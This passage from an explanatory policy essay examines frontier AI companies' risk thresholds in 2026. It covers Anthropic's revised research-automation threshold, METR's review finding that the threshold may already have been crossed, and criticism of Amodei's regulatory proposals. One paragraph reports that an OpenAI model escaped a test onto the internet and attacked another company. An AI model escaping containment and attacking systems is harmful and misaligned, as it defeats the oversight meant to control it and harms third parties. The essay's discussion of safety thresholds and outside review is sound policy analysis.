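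Anthropic's record gives the critics some support. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that ruling out its earlier research threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It revised the wording in April and again in July. Under the July wording, AI progress at a constant or slowing rate would not count towards the threshold, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. The change is reasonable because the threshold is supposed to detect a runaway loop, but it also made the threshold harder to meet.

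In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the factor was 1.97, closer to 2 than a reader of the public version would likely have guessed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking it hadn't.

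This also shows that outside review can work, because METR was able to publish its disagreement. Review is harder now that Anthropic treats the threshold as met based on what it expects. An expectation can give an earlier warning than a benchmark trend, which reflects only research that people have already done. But Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, so the public can't check its reasoning.

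A threshold for research ability can also miss dangers that don't require AI to automate research. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model escaped from a test onto the internet and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. In September OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity.

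The companies answer that they have separate thresholds for weapons and, at OpenAI and Google, for cyberattacks. Anthropic added one for research because it believes faster AI progress could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. That justifies a research threshold, but if a government had written only that threshold into law, the July attack would not have triggered it.

Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes its regulation for its own benefit, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Audits and resident evaluators would indeed take up a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's. A law that slowed every leading company would also protect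 Anthropic's position better than if Anthropic slowed down alone.

However, a waiting period would apply only to much stronger new models, so it would mainly burden the leading developers. Anthropic's policy also recommends avoiding unnecessary burdens on smaller developers.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of Amodei for nearly the opposite reason. Karpf agrees the commercial race is dangerous and wants regulation, but doesn't think the company winning the race should design the rules. Amodei himself has written that large technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves. Congress could adopt the waiting period and let a public agency decide when it starts and how long it lasts. That would meet much of Karpf's objection, and some of Sacks's, because Anthropic would no longer control the rule it proposed.
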